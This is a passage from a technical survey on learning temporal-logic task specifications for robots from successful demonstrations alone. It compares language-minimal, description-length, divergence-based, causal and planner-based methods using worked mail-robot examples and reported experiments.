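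The third would be harmful as an instruction. Applied at the first step, it requires any drone that ever reaches the target to start there, so it forbids flying to the target from anywhere else. It may still have described the recorded flights accurately. The learner searches for a narrow formula that fits the data and cannot check whether anyone would want a drone to obey it.

### A fragment with a single answer

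*Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020) avoids ties by restricting the language to properties that can be written in both LTL and ACTL, a logic about all the possible futures of a system. The method works with infinite traces. *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* (Gavran, 2022) describes it in detail.

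Every property in this fragment breaks down into chains, each describing one way to fail. For G(m → F d), one chain with two states is enough. A trace can move from the first state to the second at a pick-up with no delivery in the same step, and can stay in the second only while no delivery comes. The trace fails if it can stay there forever.

The user sets n, the maximum number of states in a chain. The learner finds all chains of up to n states that accept every demonstration and combines them into one automaton. The resulting language is unique for a given n, because any two rules that fit the demonstrations can be combined without making a chain longer. A larger n can only narrow the language or leave it unchanged. Limiting formula size in LTLf does not guarantee a unique language, since joining two formulas with ∧ usually produces a larger one.

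Gavran reports tests of the learner on ten properties from the specification of an industrial on-chip bus, with 50,000 examples of each. The learner recovered the exact language of all ten when the chain length was right. Nine properties needed chains of two states, and one needed three.

Setting the limit higher than necessary could make the learner much slower. For G(a → (b ∨ c ∨ d)), it finished in 0.8 seconds with chains of two states but timed out after ten minutes with chains of three. Gavran describes choosing the chain length automatically as an open problem.

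The results were much worse with few examples. The tightest automaton then became very large and hard to read, and the program often timed out. This would be expected, because the method includes every rule the examples happen not to break.

For example, suppose the two mail-robot demonstrations continue forever with empty steps. A chain of three states can express G(m → X ¬d), which forbids a delivery in the step after a pick-up. Neither demonstration contains such a delivery, so a learner with n = 3 must include the rule. Its answer doesn't help the person, even if it is unique, because it forbids prompt delivery.

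### Experts demonstrate only part of what they allow

The main objection to language minimality is that it treats whatever the demonstrator never did as forbidden. This is reasonable if the demonstrations are a broad sample of everything allowed. Gavran notes that the method for the restricted fragment eventually finds the same property however the traces are distributed, as long as every permitted trace has some chance of appearing. The tests on bus properties met this condition because the examples were random traces that satisfied the rule.

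A competent demonstrator takes a short route, does not wait, and stops when the job is done. Every demonstration may therefore have the same two-step delay, even though the person would accept a delivery after three steps or ten.

The harm this does depends on how the formula is used. A monitor that checks the robot against it would raise false alarms, which are annoying but may be tolerable. A planner could be left with no solution. If a blocked corridor makes the trip take three steps, no trace both delivers the mail and respects the two-step delay, so the robot must break the learned rule or leave the mail undelivered.

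An advantage of choosing the most specific formula is that further successful demonstrations can correct a formula that is too narrow, but not one that is too general. This correction requires a successful demonstration that violates the formula, and more demonstrations from the same efficient expert may not include one.

Occasional lapses from habit help the learner only slowly. Suppose a demonstrator has ten habits and independently breaks each one in 1% of demonstrations. It would take about 290 demonstrations on average for every habit to be broken at least once. Gavran doubts that a person instructing a robot can be expected to give more than a handful of examples.

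It would help if the person deliberately demonstrated detours, pauses and second deliveries, but they would have to guess which harmless habits the learner might mistake for rules. Lowering the size limit also removes some accidental rules, but it can remove real requirements too. For the mail robot, the hazard-zone ban and the two-step delay both add to the formula's size, and nothing in the demonstrations marks one as more important.

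Language minimality is therefore better suited to summarising a large and varied log than to learning a task from a few expert runs. Taking the expert's efficiency into account would help with learning from expert runs. If two steps is the shortest possible trip, an efficient robot would take two steps with or without a rule about delays, so the demonstrations are not evidence for the rule. Roy and colleagues mention work by Glen Chou and others that assumes the demonstrator is optimising some objective, though Roy and colleagues' own method does not assume this.

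## Scoring a formula by how unlikely its success would be by chance

A size limit excludes every formula above it and treats the rest equally. A learner can instead score each formula by weighing its length against how much it rules out, because an agent rarely succeeds at a demanding task by chance. Every random trace satisfies "true", so satisfying it is no evidence that anyone intended it. Only one in 16 of the four-step traces avoids the hazard zone, so ten random traces would all avoid it about once in a trillion tries. Such a score removes trivially true formulas without any negative examples. The formula that scores best then depends on the number of demonstrations, the penalty for length and what the learner counts as random.

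### Counting bits

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. It selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest complete description of the data. The description consists of the hypothesis and whatever else a reader needs to reconstruct the data.

For a temporal formula, the first part grows with the formula's size. The second part must state which of the allowed traces each demonstration was. Picking out one of K equally likely traces takes log₂ K bits, so the total for N demonstrations is

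bits for the formula + N × log₂ K

The formula "true" allows all 4096 four-step traces, so encoding each demonstration takes 12 bits, the same as writing out the trace's twelve entries. The intended formula, G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d), allows 208 traces and needs 7.7 bits per demonstration. The formula that accepts only the two original demonstrations needs 1 bit to identify which one occurred.

We also need to count the bits it takes to write each formula. The notation has twelve symbols (three propositions, "true" and eight operators), which fit in a four-bit code, so suppose that each distinct subformula takes 4 bits. A real code would need somewhat more to record how the subformulas fit together. The following table gives the totals if the person keeps repeating the same two runs.

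| Formula | Bits for the formula | Bits per demonstration | Total for 2 | Total for 10 | Total for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 4 | 12 | 28 | 124 | 244 |
| G ¬h | 12 | 8 | 28 | 92 | 172 |
| F(m ∧ F d) | 20 | 11.7 | 43.4 | 137 | 254 |
| G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) | 36 | 7.7 | 51.4 | 113 | 190 |
| the intended formula plus the two-step delay | 48 | 4.3 | 56.6 | 91.2 | 134.4 |
| exactly these two traces | 96 | 1 | 98 | 106 | 116 |

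With two demonstrations, "true" ties with G ¬h, and from the third G ¬h has the lowest total. The version with the accidental delay has the lowest total from the tenth demonstration, and the exact pair from the fifteenth. The pair's formula is 60 bits longer than the intended one but saves 6.7 bits per demonstration, so its total stays higher than the intended formula's through eight demonstrations and is lower from the ninth.

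The intended formula never has the lowest total, no matter how many bits c each subformula adds. Its total falls below that of G ¬h only after about 20c demonstrations, but the version with the delay has a lower total than the intended formula after only 0.9c.

More varied demonstrations solve part of the problem. A prompt delivery rules out the formula that requires a delay, and any third trace rules out the formula that accepts only the original two. The learner could add each new trace to its list, but every addition takes at least 8 bits, because it needs at least two more subformulas, a disjunction and a description of the trace. The intended formula takes 7.7 bits to cover a new demonstration, so if every run is different, adding a trace to the list always takes more bits.

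However, the intended formula still has to score better than G ¬h. The requirement to deliver the mail adds 24 bits to the formula and saves only 0.3 bits per demonstration, because 208 of the 256 hazard-free traces include a delivery anyway. The intended formula therefore needs 81 demonstrations to score better. With ten-step traces, over 99% of the hazard-free traces would include a delivery, and the intended formula would need 2831 demonstrations. A learner that used this score would learn the prohibition almost at once but the delivery requirement very late.

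Linguists have made the same kind of calculation for children. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) compares two grammars that differ only in that one contains a restriction, such as a rule about when speakers can contract "is". The number of bits the restriction saves on ordinary text can be used to estimate how many years of listening a child would need to learn it.

Successful demonstrations still cannot refute "true". The bit count only makes it unlikely, by assuming that the demonstrations are random draws from the traces the intended formula allows. A person who repeats one efficient run breaks that assumption, and the learner then selects longer formulas that describe the person's habits.

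The count also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which a formula that takes L bits to describe has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ. As demonstrations accumulate, a restrictive formula with a low prior can become more probable than a simpler one. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) uses a similar trade-off to compute posterior probabilities for formulas.

*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it matters to include the description length of the data in the score, although it covers logic programs and not temporal formulas. An older score added a program's size to its number of errors. With only positive examples, the best program by that score classified everything as true. The new score also includes the length of the description needed to pick out the examples from everything the program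 accepts. On datasets with only positive examples, an approximate version of the new score raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative test cases) by 9.2 percentage points. The description length of the examples falls to zero for a program that accepts only the examples it has seen, so only the description length of the program itself discourages memorising.

### Description length for LTL

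In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples*, Göbl (2023) applied the principle to LTL, aiming to avoid the size limit that Roy and colleagues need. A limit remained in practice, because the candidates were 5000 random formulas of length up to 15 and their subformulas. Göbl generated 50 satisfying traces for each pattern from two earlier studies and ranked the candidates that fitted the traces.

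On finite traces of ten steps, the best ranking put the correct formula or an equivalent one at or near the top for almost all the restrictive patterns, such as "a never happens". It found none of the patterns that require something to happen eventually. This was partly because Göbl counted a finite trace as satisfying a formula if some infinite continuation of it would. Any finite trace can continue to an eventual pick-up, so F m, which requires one, rules out no more traces than "true" does.

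Göbl got better results with infinite traces. With 50 traces, the best ranking included the correct pattern in its top five answers for six of the ten patterns from Ehlers and colleagues. With 1000 traces, it did so for all ten. Ehlers and colleagues had used up to 50,000 traces.

Unlike the bit count above, Göbl's rankings include the number of allowed traces once, instead of once for every demonstration. Repeating a demonstration therefore has no effect, and new ones matter only if they refute a candidate. This prevents the slide towards the exact pair, but the designer of the ranking must still decide how to balance length and specificity. In one set of tests, only one of three rankings could find the pattern "a happens eventually", which it did with 1000 traces, and that ranking missed a more restrictive pattern that the other two found.

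### Comparing the demonstrator with random actions

Counting traces treats every combination of propositions as equally likely, which they rarely are in a real environment. If the hazard zone is one tile in a large building, a robot that wanders at random will seldom enter it, so avoiding it shows little skill. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore compared the demonstrator with an agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random in the same environment. They pointed out that the random agent satisfies G true just as the demonstrator does.

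The method compares the demonstrator with a random agent by violation cost, which is the smallest number of steps one must delete from a run for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A formula's score is the demonstrator's cost minus the random agent's, so lower scores are better and the formula "true" scores 0. The method also counts the symbols in each formula and uses a genetic search to look for formulas that no other formula beats on both measures.

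This scoring method ruled out the formula "true" but still allowed formulas that can never be satisfied. In one test, an agent kept trying to reach a good state, and each attempt had a 1% chance of success. The intended formula was G good. When Kasenberg and Scheutz judged the agent by the states it visited, G false scored the same as G good, and the search returned G false in 18 of 20 runs. When they judged it by the actions it chose, the search returned G good in all 20 runs.

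In another test, with a vacuum-cleaning robot, the search never returned the intended formula. A shorter formula, which requires the room to become clean again and again, scored better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the shorter formulas may describe the robot's behaviour better than the intended one, since they are simpler and lead to the same runs.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made the comparison with random actions into a probability. For each formula, let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it and q the probability that a random run does. They assume nothing about the demonstrator except that it satisfies the formula at rate p. A run that satisfies the formula is then p/q times as likely to come from the demonstrator as from the random agent, and a run that violates it is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. The average logarithm of these ratios over the demonstrations is

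p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Using base-2 logarithms expresses it in bits per demonstration. A formula and its negation have the same divergence, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. They give a score of 0 to any formula for which p is below q.

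For "true", p and q are both 1, and the score is 0. If every demonstration satisfies a formula, p is 1, the second term disappears, and the score is −log₂ q. Such a formula therefore scores higher than "true" if random runs sometimes violate it. The less often random runs satisfy it, the higher it scores.

Suppose that random actions make all 4096 four-step traces equally likely. The intended formula then has q = 208/4096, or about 5%, and scores 4.3 bits per demonstration, the same as its reduction from "true" in the bit count (12 − 7.7). A formula that accepts only the two demonstrations scores 11 bits. Even a formula that accepts one demonstration and rejects every other trace, including the second demonstration, scores 5 bits, which is more than the intended formula.

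Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that among nested formulas that accept the same demonstrations, none scores higher than the most specific. When every demonstration succeeds, the learner therefore again looks for a language-minimal formula, using q to break ties. The score does not penalise length, so only the hypothesis class can prevent the learner from memorising the demonstrations.

### The gridworld test

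The result of the experiment depended heavily on the hypothesis class. A robot on a grid already had two rules, to reach a recharging tile and to avoid lava. An operator gave it five demonstrations to teach it a third, that it must dry off before recharging if it has touched water.

Each candidate combined the known task with one extra rule from a small grammar. The rule required a condition to hold either always or at least once. The condition could contain at most one implication, with at most two tile colours on each side. Removing the impossible combinations left 930 candidates, and the learner picked exactly the intended rule.

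Vacuous rules do not raise the score. One alternative in the class requires the robot to be wet before it enters lava. The known task already bans lava, so adding this rule excludes no further runs and leaves the score unchanged. The drying rule scores higher because it excludes runs in which a random robot recharges while wet.

It is less clear how well the score would handle accidental regularities. The learner could not have made the mistake of listing the five runs or requiring an exact delay, because the grammar could not express either. The test also covered only one task, and the operator gave the demonstrations specifically to convey the missing rule. It shows that the score can pick out a rule from a well-chosen class, but not that a learner could succeed without such a class.

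### What counts as random

The learner needs a model of the environment to calculate q. Without one, it could use shuffled recordings as the random baseline. Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* with rules mined from network traffic. One rule accounted for 99% of the events it was supposed to explain, but it did just as well on the shuffled events, so its high score was no evidence that the order mattered. They warn against simplifying such a rule for that reason alone. This rule looks for a matching event within four seconds, and requiring one in the same packet instead would lower its score by 78 percentage points.

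For the mail robot, shuffling the four steps of either demonstration puts the pick-up before the delivery half the time, so F(m ∧ F d) scores 1 bit. The accidental rule G(m → XX d) holds for a sixth of the orders and scores 2.6 bits. Whether a safety rule scores above 0 can depend on the baseline. G ¬h, which bans the hazard zone, scores 0 under shuffling, the same as "true", because no rearrangement can introduce a hazard, but it scores 4 bits when all traces are equally likely.

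### Scoring the choices instead of the outcome

The divergence score depends only on whether each run satisfied the formula. When actions have uncertain effects, an agent can succeed by luck or fail despite good choices. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) therefore scores the agent's choices.

For each candidate formula, one method models how an agent trying to satisfy it would act at each step without knowing what the environment will do next. It adjusts how consistently the agent makes good choices until the agent succeeds as often as the demonstrator did, then calculates how likely that agent would be to produce the demonstrations. The method compares this likelihood with the likelihood under "true", a formula that every behavior satisfies, so an agent pursuing it acts at random. The logarithm of the ratio is positive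 when the candidate formula predicts the demonstrator's choices better than chance.

One test of this method used a grid where the robot slips left with probability 1/32 at each step. The task was to recharge within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if wet. The learner received six unlabeled demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and could not dry off in time.

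| Candidate task | Log likelihood relative to "true" |
|---|---|
| true | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| recharge | 5 |
| avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| avoid lava, and recharge | 4 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| all three requirements | 27 |

The full task ranked first despite the failed run. The values are natural logarithms, so the demonstrations are e¹² (about 160,000) times as likely under the full task as under the same task without the lava rule.

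The lava rule alone scored far below "true", although it is more specific. The causal score allows this because a formula also predicts how careful the agent will be. Under the divergence score, no formula can score below "true", which gets the minimum score of 0.

Suppose the mail robot can take a safe corridor or a risky one, where it slips into the hazard zone with probability 1/32. In six demonstrations, it takes the risky corridor every time and never slips. A robot that picked corridors at random would avoid the hazard in 63 of 64 runs, so the divergence score puts G ¬h slightly above "true".

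But a robot whose only aim was to avoid the hazard zone would have favoured the safe corridor. To succeed in 99% of runs, it would have to take the risky corridor 32% of the time, compared with 50% for the random robot. The six choices are therefore 0.64⁶, or about 7%, as likely under G ¬h as under "true". The robot avoided the hazard through luck, so the causal score does not count its success as evidence for G ¬h.

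Something similar probably explains the −22. Passing close to lava makes little sense for a robot whose only task is to avoid it, but may be reasonable for one that also has to recharge within ten steps. If actions always had their intended effect, luck would play no part and the two scores would agree. A formula that every demonstration satisfied could then never score below "true".

The table also shows that the learner cannot judge requirements one at a time. Each of the two prohibitions alone scores lower than "true", so a learner that tested them separately would discard both. Adding the lava rule to "recharge" lowers the score from 5 to 4, but adding it to "recharge, but not while wet" raises it from 15 to 27.

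Scoring the demonstrator's choices also lets the learner use failed runs that aren't labeled as failures. In another example, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia gave the learner a single run, in which a robot tried and failed to reach a charger without touching lava. Under the causal score, the full task was more than three times as likely as "true", only avoiding lava, or only recharging. The earlier score ranked the full task last of the four.

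These experiments do not test whether the causal score avoids favouring formulas that memorise the demonstrations. All the candidates in the table except "true" are combinations of the three real requirements, so none includes an accidental habit. In an environment without slips, where the causal score agrees with the divergence score, a formula that listed the demonstrations would still score higher than the full task. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* does not settle how to choose which candidates to score. The later method *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) measures how surprising the demonstrations would be under each task, and guides its search with guessed labels for undemonstrated traces.

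Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider good prior probabilities essential to avoid overfitting but do not propose any. A prior that penalizes length, like the 4 bits per subformula above, would help when there are few demonstrations. But the apparent evidence for a habit grows each time the demonstrator repeats it, so with enough demonstrations it can outweigh this fixed penalty.

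## Negative examples drawn from what the demonstrator did not do

A learner can extract negative examples from successful demonstrations if it makes assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, but the labels are only as reliable as those assumptions. Suppose an expert who wants to save steps takes a 9-step route when a 5-step route is available. If the shorter route had completed the task, the expert would have taken it, so it must violate the specification. The learner can therefore label that route negative even though no one demonstrated it. Other learners assume that the demonstrator's choices should be unsurprising given the task, or that the demonstrator would have shown any behavior that was allowed.

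### A cheaper route not taken

The mail robot starts at one end of a straight corridor. The addressee's desk is 5 steps away, and the mail room is 2 steps beyond the desk. The symbol d now means that the robot opens its hatch at the desk, whether or not it holds mail. The expert drives the robot past the desk to the mail room and then back to the desk, which takes 9 steps. The learner compares this run with the shortest run that satisfies each candidate formula.

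| Formula | Cheapest run | Steps | Fits an expert who took 9 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | stay put | 0 | no |
| F d | go to the desk | 5 | no |
| F m | go to the mail room | 7 | no |
| F m ∧ F d | open the hatch at the desk on the way to the mail room | 7 | no |
| F(m ∧ F d) | go to the mail room, then back to the desk | 9 | yes |
| F m ∧ G(m → XX d) | the same, with a delivery exactly two steps after pick-up | 9 | yes |

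The five-step run satisfies F d but violates F(m ∧ F d), so labelling it as a negative example eliminates F d, which more successful demonstrations could never do.

This reasoning can only rule out formulas that are too general. If a run is optimal under one formula, it is also optimal under any more specific formula that it satisfies, because the stricter formula only removes alternatives. A formula that requires the accidental two-step delay therefore remains a candidate, and the learner needs another reason to reject it, such as a preference for short formulas.

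That preference for smaller formulas works better here than with successes alone, because "true" no longer fits. It can still select the wrong formula. The formula (F d) U m has size 4, one less than F(m ∧ F d), and its shortest run in this corridor also takes 9 steps. But (F d) U m would let a robot that starts in the mail room stop there without delivering anything. A demonstration that starts in the mail room and goes on to the desk would eliminate it.

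Detours can also provide evidence about hazards. Suppose a shortcut through the hazard zone would reduce the trip from 9 steps to 7. If the expert doesn't take it, we can rule out F(m ∧ F d), which doesn't ban the zone. But the detour is evidence only about places where entering the zone would have shortened the trip. If the shortcut lies before the mail room, ¬h U (m ∧ F d), which bans hazards only until the pick-up, fits the demonstration as well as the intended formula does, and is shorter.

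### Searching for cheaper routes

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, built a learner on this idea. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, among all the trajectories that satisfy the formula and respect the known limits on the robot's motion. The learner finds the structure of the formula in a loop:

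1. It looks for a formula of the current size that every demonstration satisfies and every negative example found so far violates. If there is none, it raises the size by one.
2. A planner searches for a trajectory that satisfies this formula at a lower cost than the demonstration.
3. If the planner finds one, the learner labels it negative and goes back to the first step. Otherwise, it returns the formula.

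The search algorithms of Roy and colleagues also generate negative examples, but those labels reflect only a preference for narrow languages. Here, the labels provide information about the task if the demonstrator actually minimises the cost.

People are rarely perfectly efficient, so Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration to cost up to 1 + δ times the minimum. If the demonstration cost c, only trajectories that cost less than c/(1 + δ) become negative examples. In the corridor, δ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 6 steps, which still eliminates F d but no longer eliminates F m ∧ F d. At δ = 0.8 the threshold is 5 steps, which eliminates neither formula.

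The learner may also need to work out where in space each proposition is true. Chou and colleagues do this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a set of equations that hold at a local minimum of a constrained optimisation problem. Roughly, if a small change would improve a path, some constraint must forbid the change. A path that bends in the middle of an open floor is probably touching the edge of a region it must enter or avoid, so the bend helps to locate the edge. In a small test with a known formula, the demonstrator left the straight path to visit a box. TeLEx, an earlier tool that looks for a tight fit to the data, found different boxes depending on where its search settled. The method of Chou and colleagues recovered the true box.

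Running the planner is slow, so the learner can first apply a faster test called spec-optimality. If the demonstrator touched a region and could have saved effort by avoiding it, the formula must require the visit. This rules out "visit p or q" when the demonstrator went out of the way to visit both. The test often cannot establish the order of the visits, because skipping either one violates both "p, then q" and "p and q in any order", so the learner still needs the planner to distinguish these two formulas.

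### What the guarantees cover

Chou and colleagues prove that the loop is complete under three assumptions: the planner always finds a trajectory if one exists, each demonstration is locally optimal for its high-level plan, and the true formula is in the hypothesis class. Under these assumptions, if some formula makes every demonstration optimal, the loop returns the shortest such formula.

They also prove a guarantee about regions when the formula's structure and the cost are known. Several regions may fit the demonstrations, so the algorithm identifies the points inside all of them and the points outside all of them. These points are classified correctly because the true region is among those that fit. A planner that relies only on such points satisfies the task whichever region is true.

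Neither result guarantees that the learner finds the intended formula, because two formulas may have equally efficient runs. In one example, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From a demonstration on one floor plan, the learner returned a formula that did not require the coffee machine to come before the goal, because the correct order was no less efficient on that floor. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. Given both demonstrations, the learner first proposed a formula that allowed the robot to visit the three places in any order. The planner found a more efficient trajectory that satisfied this formula, and the learner then proposed the true one.

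The guarantee also requires a planner that always finds a trajectory when one exists. For robots with complicated dynamics, Chou and colleagues instead use a nonlinear optimiser that can miss one. If it misses a trajectory with a lower objective value, the learner may accept a formula that is too general.

### The arm and the quadrotor

In a simulated test, a robot arm with seven joints had to press a button to fill a cup, grasp it and take it to a customer, keeping it upright once grasped. Chou and colleagues recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and set δ to 0.7. Both demonstrations passed through an area where the robot could have handed over the cup, but this area was irrelevant to the task, so the demonstrations would have been easy to misread. The learner knew roughly where each region was.

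It needed three proposals, each taking about 30 minutes. The first allowed the arm to visit the button and the cup in either order, and required the cup to be upright only from the customer onwards. The planner found trajectories with a lower objective value that grasped the cup too early or tilted it on the way. The second proposal fixed the tilting, and the third was the true formula. None of the proposals included the hand-over region, because passing through it had not raised the trajectories' objective value and a formula of that size could not fit it.

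The researchers had added operators for "a before b" and "a from b onwards" to the language. This made the true formula short, so the test is weaker evidence of how the learner would do with ordinary LTL operators.

A simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions and avoid a building. The learner had to find the regions, the formula and the weights in the cost function, and took 44 minutes. It did not need the planner, because spec-optimality is enough when the visits can come in any order. With one demonstration, it swapped the labels of the building and one region. With two or more, it found the right formula, and with all four it also recovered the regions and cost weights exactly.

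### Other reasons for a detour

An expert may avoid a route because it is unpleasant or wasteful, not because it is forbidden. If the learner assumes the expert is minimizing steps when the expert is in fact saving battery, it will wrongly treat a short route up a steep ramp as a negative example. Chou and colleagues' method can learn part of the cost function along with the formula, but the search may then never end.

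Learning the cost creates another ambiguity. Suppose the shortcut through the hazard zone saves 2 steps. A ban on the zone would explain why the expert didn't take the shortcut, but so would any entry cost of more than 2 steps. If the safe corridor is blocked, a robot that learned the cost goes through the hazard zone, while one that learned the ban stays where it is. The quadrotor test avoided this problem because the unknown weights applied to movement along each axis and to changes in rotation speed, so the cost could not penalize entering a particular area.

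The expert may also not know about the shortcut. The planner searches the whole map, including doors the expert has never noticed, and treats every shorter route as one the expert rejected.

Estimating δ from repeated demonstrations does not solve this. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) fits a Weibull distribution to the costs of repeated runs to estimate the lowest possible cost. In its test, the best of 25 runs cost 3.274 and the true minimum was 3.25. The estimate, after a correction for uncertainty, was 3.248. This gave δ = 0.008, slightly above the true value of 0.007, as it should be to avoid false negatives. But all 25 runs were imperfect versions of the optimal path. If an expert did not know about a shortcut, the costs would cluster around the best route the expert knew, and the estimate of δ would be much too low.

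A demonstrator's habit can affect which formula the learner infers if it makes the behavior less efficient. For example, a courier who always walks past reception to say hello makes every trip longer, so the learner looks for a formula that requires the visit. A habit that doesn't lengthen the trip, like passing through the hand-over region, doesn't have this effect. The loop also never withdraws a negative label, so a false one keeps excluding the correct formula.

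### Paths that would make the demonstrations less surprising

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* replaces the assumption of near-optimal behaviour with a model of an agent that usually succeeds but sometimes makes poor choices. The model is the maximum-entropy one used for the causal score. The method learns deterministic finite automata, and each round has three steps:

1. It samples a small automaton that fits the labels guessed so far.
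2. It models an agent pursuing that task and finds where the demonstrator's choices would have been surprising.
3. It chooses a path that departs from a demonstration, or continues beyond its end, and reverses the label the automaton gives it.

If the demonstrator passed up a path that would have completed the candidate task, the method labels that path negative. If the demonstrator's own choice looks too risky, the method may label a possible continuation positive. It scores each automaton by adding the length of its description to the negative log probability of the demonstrations. Every ten rounds, it returns to an earlier set of labels, favouring those with good scores, so it can abandon a bad guess, unlike the loop of Chou and colleagues.

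The two experiments used a grid task like the one that tested the causal score (recharge, avoid lava, and dry off before recharging if wet), with wind that sometimes pushes the agent down. In one demonstration, the agent slips into water and takes a detour to dry off. The detour would be surprising if the agent's only aims were to recharge and avoid lava, so the method labels a direct path from the water to the charger as a negative example. A small automaton that fits this label includes the drying rule.

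In the first experiment, the learner received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the tile colours. It learned the drying rule and that entering lava makes success impossible. In the second experiment, it started with the rules for recharging and lava, but received only the unfinished run through the water. It again learned the drying rule, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds.

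The researchers compared their full method with listing automata from smallest to largest, and with a version of the method that chose at random where to depart from the demonstrations. The full method found better-scoring automata in fewer rounds in both experiments. It took 542 seconds in the first, compared with 617 for listing and 764 for random departures. In the second, it took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for listing and 464 for random departures.

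The learned automata still differed from the true one, partly because some differences did not affect behaviour within the 15-step planning horizon. The researchers had also removed blank tiles from the labelled examples and merged repeated colours, which biased the search towards automata that do not count. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would learn an accidental two-step delay.

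The researchers set the modelled agent's rationality, which controls how strongly it prefers actions likely to lead to success, to 10. Without wind, each path that completes the task would then be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as each path that fails. Labelling any undemonstrated successful path negative would make the demonstrations more likely, because fewer successful paths would share the probability. Minimising surprise alone would therefore favour a task that allows only the demonstrated paths, but the penalty for larger automata prevents this.

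The method can also fail when two actions have the same effect. If the demonstrator finishes a task with one of them, the method may treat the other as a rejected alternative and label the path that uses it negative, even though that path reaches the same result. One proposed fix is to treat actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values. This does not help when the demonstrator was unaware of an alternative, because the model still assumes that they knew about every available action.

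### Treating what never appears as improbable

A third group of learners uses frequency and needs no planner to find negative examples. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, learn a probabilistic automaton, which assigns a probability to each transition and to stopping in each state. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path. A trace with probability zero is outside the learned language, and a more probable trace counts as one the demonstrator prefers.

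The learner first arranges the demonstrations in a tree, with a branch wherever they differ, and counts how many follow each branch. It then merges states that seem to have similar futures. Before any merging, the two original mail-robot demonstrations, ({m}, {}, {d}, {}) and ({}, {m}, {}, {d}), each have probability 1/2 and every other trace has probability zero.

Suppose the learner merges the starting state with the state reached after one empty step. The merged state has one recorded empty step, which now leads back to the same state, and two recorded pick-ups, so an empty step has probability 1/3 and a pick-up has probability 2/3. The robot may now wait any number of steps before picking up the mail, although each additional step makes the trace less probable.

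The learner treats the two-step delay after pick-up as a rule unless it also merges the state just after a pick-up with the state one step later, which would allow a delay of any length. Some algorithms, such as ALERGIA, use a statistical test to decide whether two states are similar enough to merge. If all 100 demonstrations have the same delay, these two states look very different, because the robot never delivers from the first and always delivers from the second. The test should then keep them apart, so the learner gives prompt delivery probability zero because the robot's habit was so consistent.

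Merging also cannot introduce a set of propositions that no demonstration contains. The two demonstrations contain only {}, {m} and {d}, so the other five possible sets have probability zero at every step. Four of them include h, so the ban on the hazard zone follows automatically. The fifth is {m, d}, so the learner also forbids picking up and delivering mail in the same step, which the task does not require.

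Merging states can still create dangerous traces from familiar steps. In Watanabe and colleagues' example, an underwater robot may enter a coral reef but must leave at the next step. If a merge creates a loop, the robot could stay there. The user therefore supplies a safety formula, which provides unlimited negative examples and rules out the specification that accepts everything. The learner can remove unsafe traces at the end, but this changes the remaining probabilities and may distort the demonstrator's preferences. Watanabe and colleagues instead track the safety rule throughout learning and merge two states only if they are at the same stage of it. They prove that the result never accepts an unsafe trace. The negative examples come from a person who could write down the safety rule, not from the demonstrations.

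Frequency is also an unreliable measure of preference, because a trace records what the environment did as well as what the demonstrator chose. A car journey with emergency braking has a low probability because pedestrians seldom step into the road, not because the driver prefers not to brake. An event that appears in no demonstration is a bigger problem. If a spill reached the mail robot, as in the earlier example, the learned automaton would permit no next step.

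### Learning actions without negative evidence

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) learns a model of a robot's actions from pictures taken before and after each one. For every action, the learner must find the preconditions, the facts that have to be true before the robot can perform it. A learner that sees only successful actions cannot rule out that they have no preconditions, just as a learner that sees only successful demonstrations cannot rule out the specification "true".

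The learner therefore treats an action as impossible in a state if the data contain no example of it there, though it can make exceptions at a penalty. Ajith and Chamzas tested the learner without this negative evidence on two versions of a table-setting task, one simulated and one using real photographs.

| Task | Negative evidence | Unobserved state-action pairs that the model allows | Distinct states learned |
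|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | yes | 9 | 101 |
| Simulated | no | 6864 | 2 |
| Real photographs | yes | 13 | 71 |
| Real photographs | no | 6893 | 2 |

With negative evidence, the learner solved every planning problem on the real photographs, and its success on the simulated task declined only for longer plans. Without negative evidence, planning success fell to 0% on both tasks, although the models still reproduced every observed transition. Requiring the model to keep at least the correct number of distinct states prevented the collapse to two states, but the model allowed just as many unobserved actions as before, and planning remained poor.

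Ajith and Chamzas acknowledge that an unobserved action may be one that nobody tried. In one simulated problem, the shortest plan in the recorded data had 20 actions, although four would have been enough on the actual table. The four-action plan passed through an arrangement the robot never encountered during data collection. The researchers did not count this as a failure because they tested plans against a map of the recorded part of the task.

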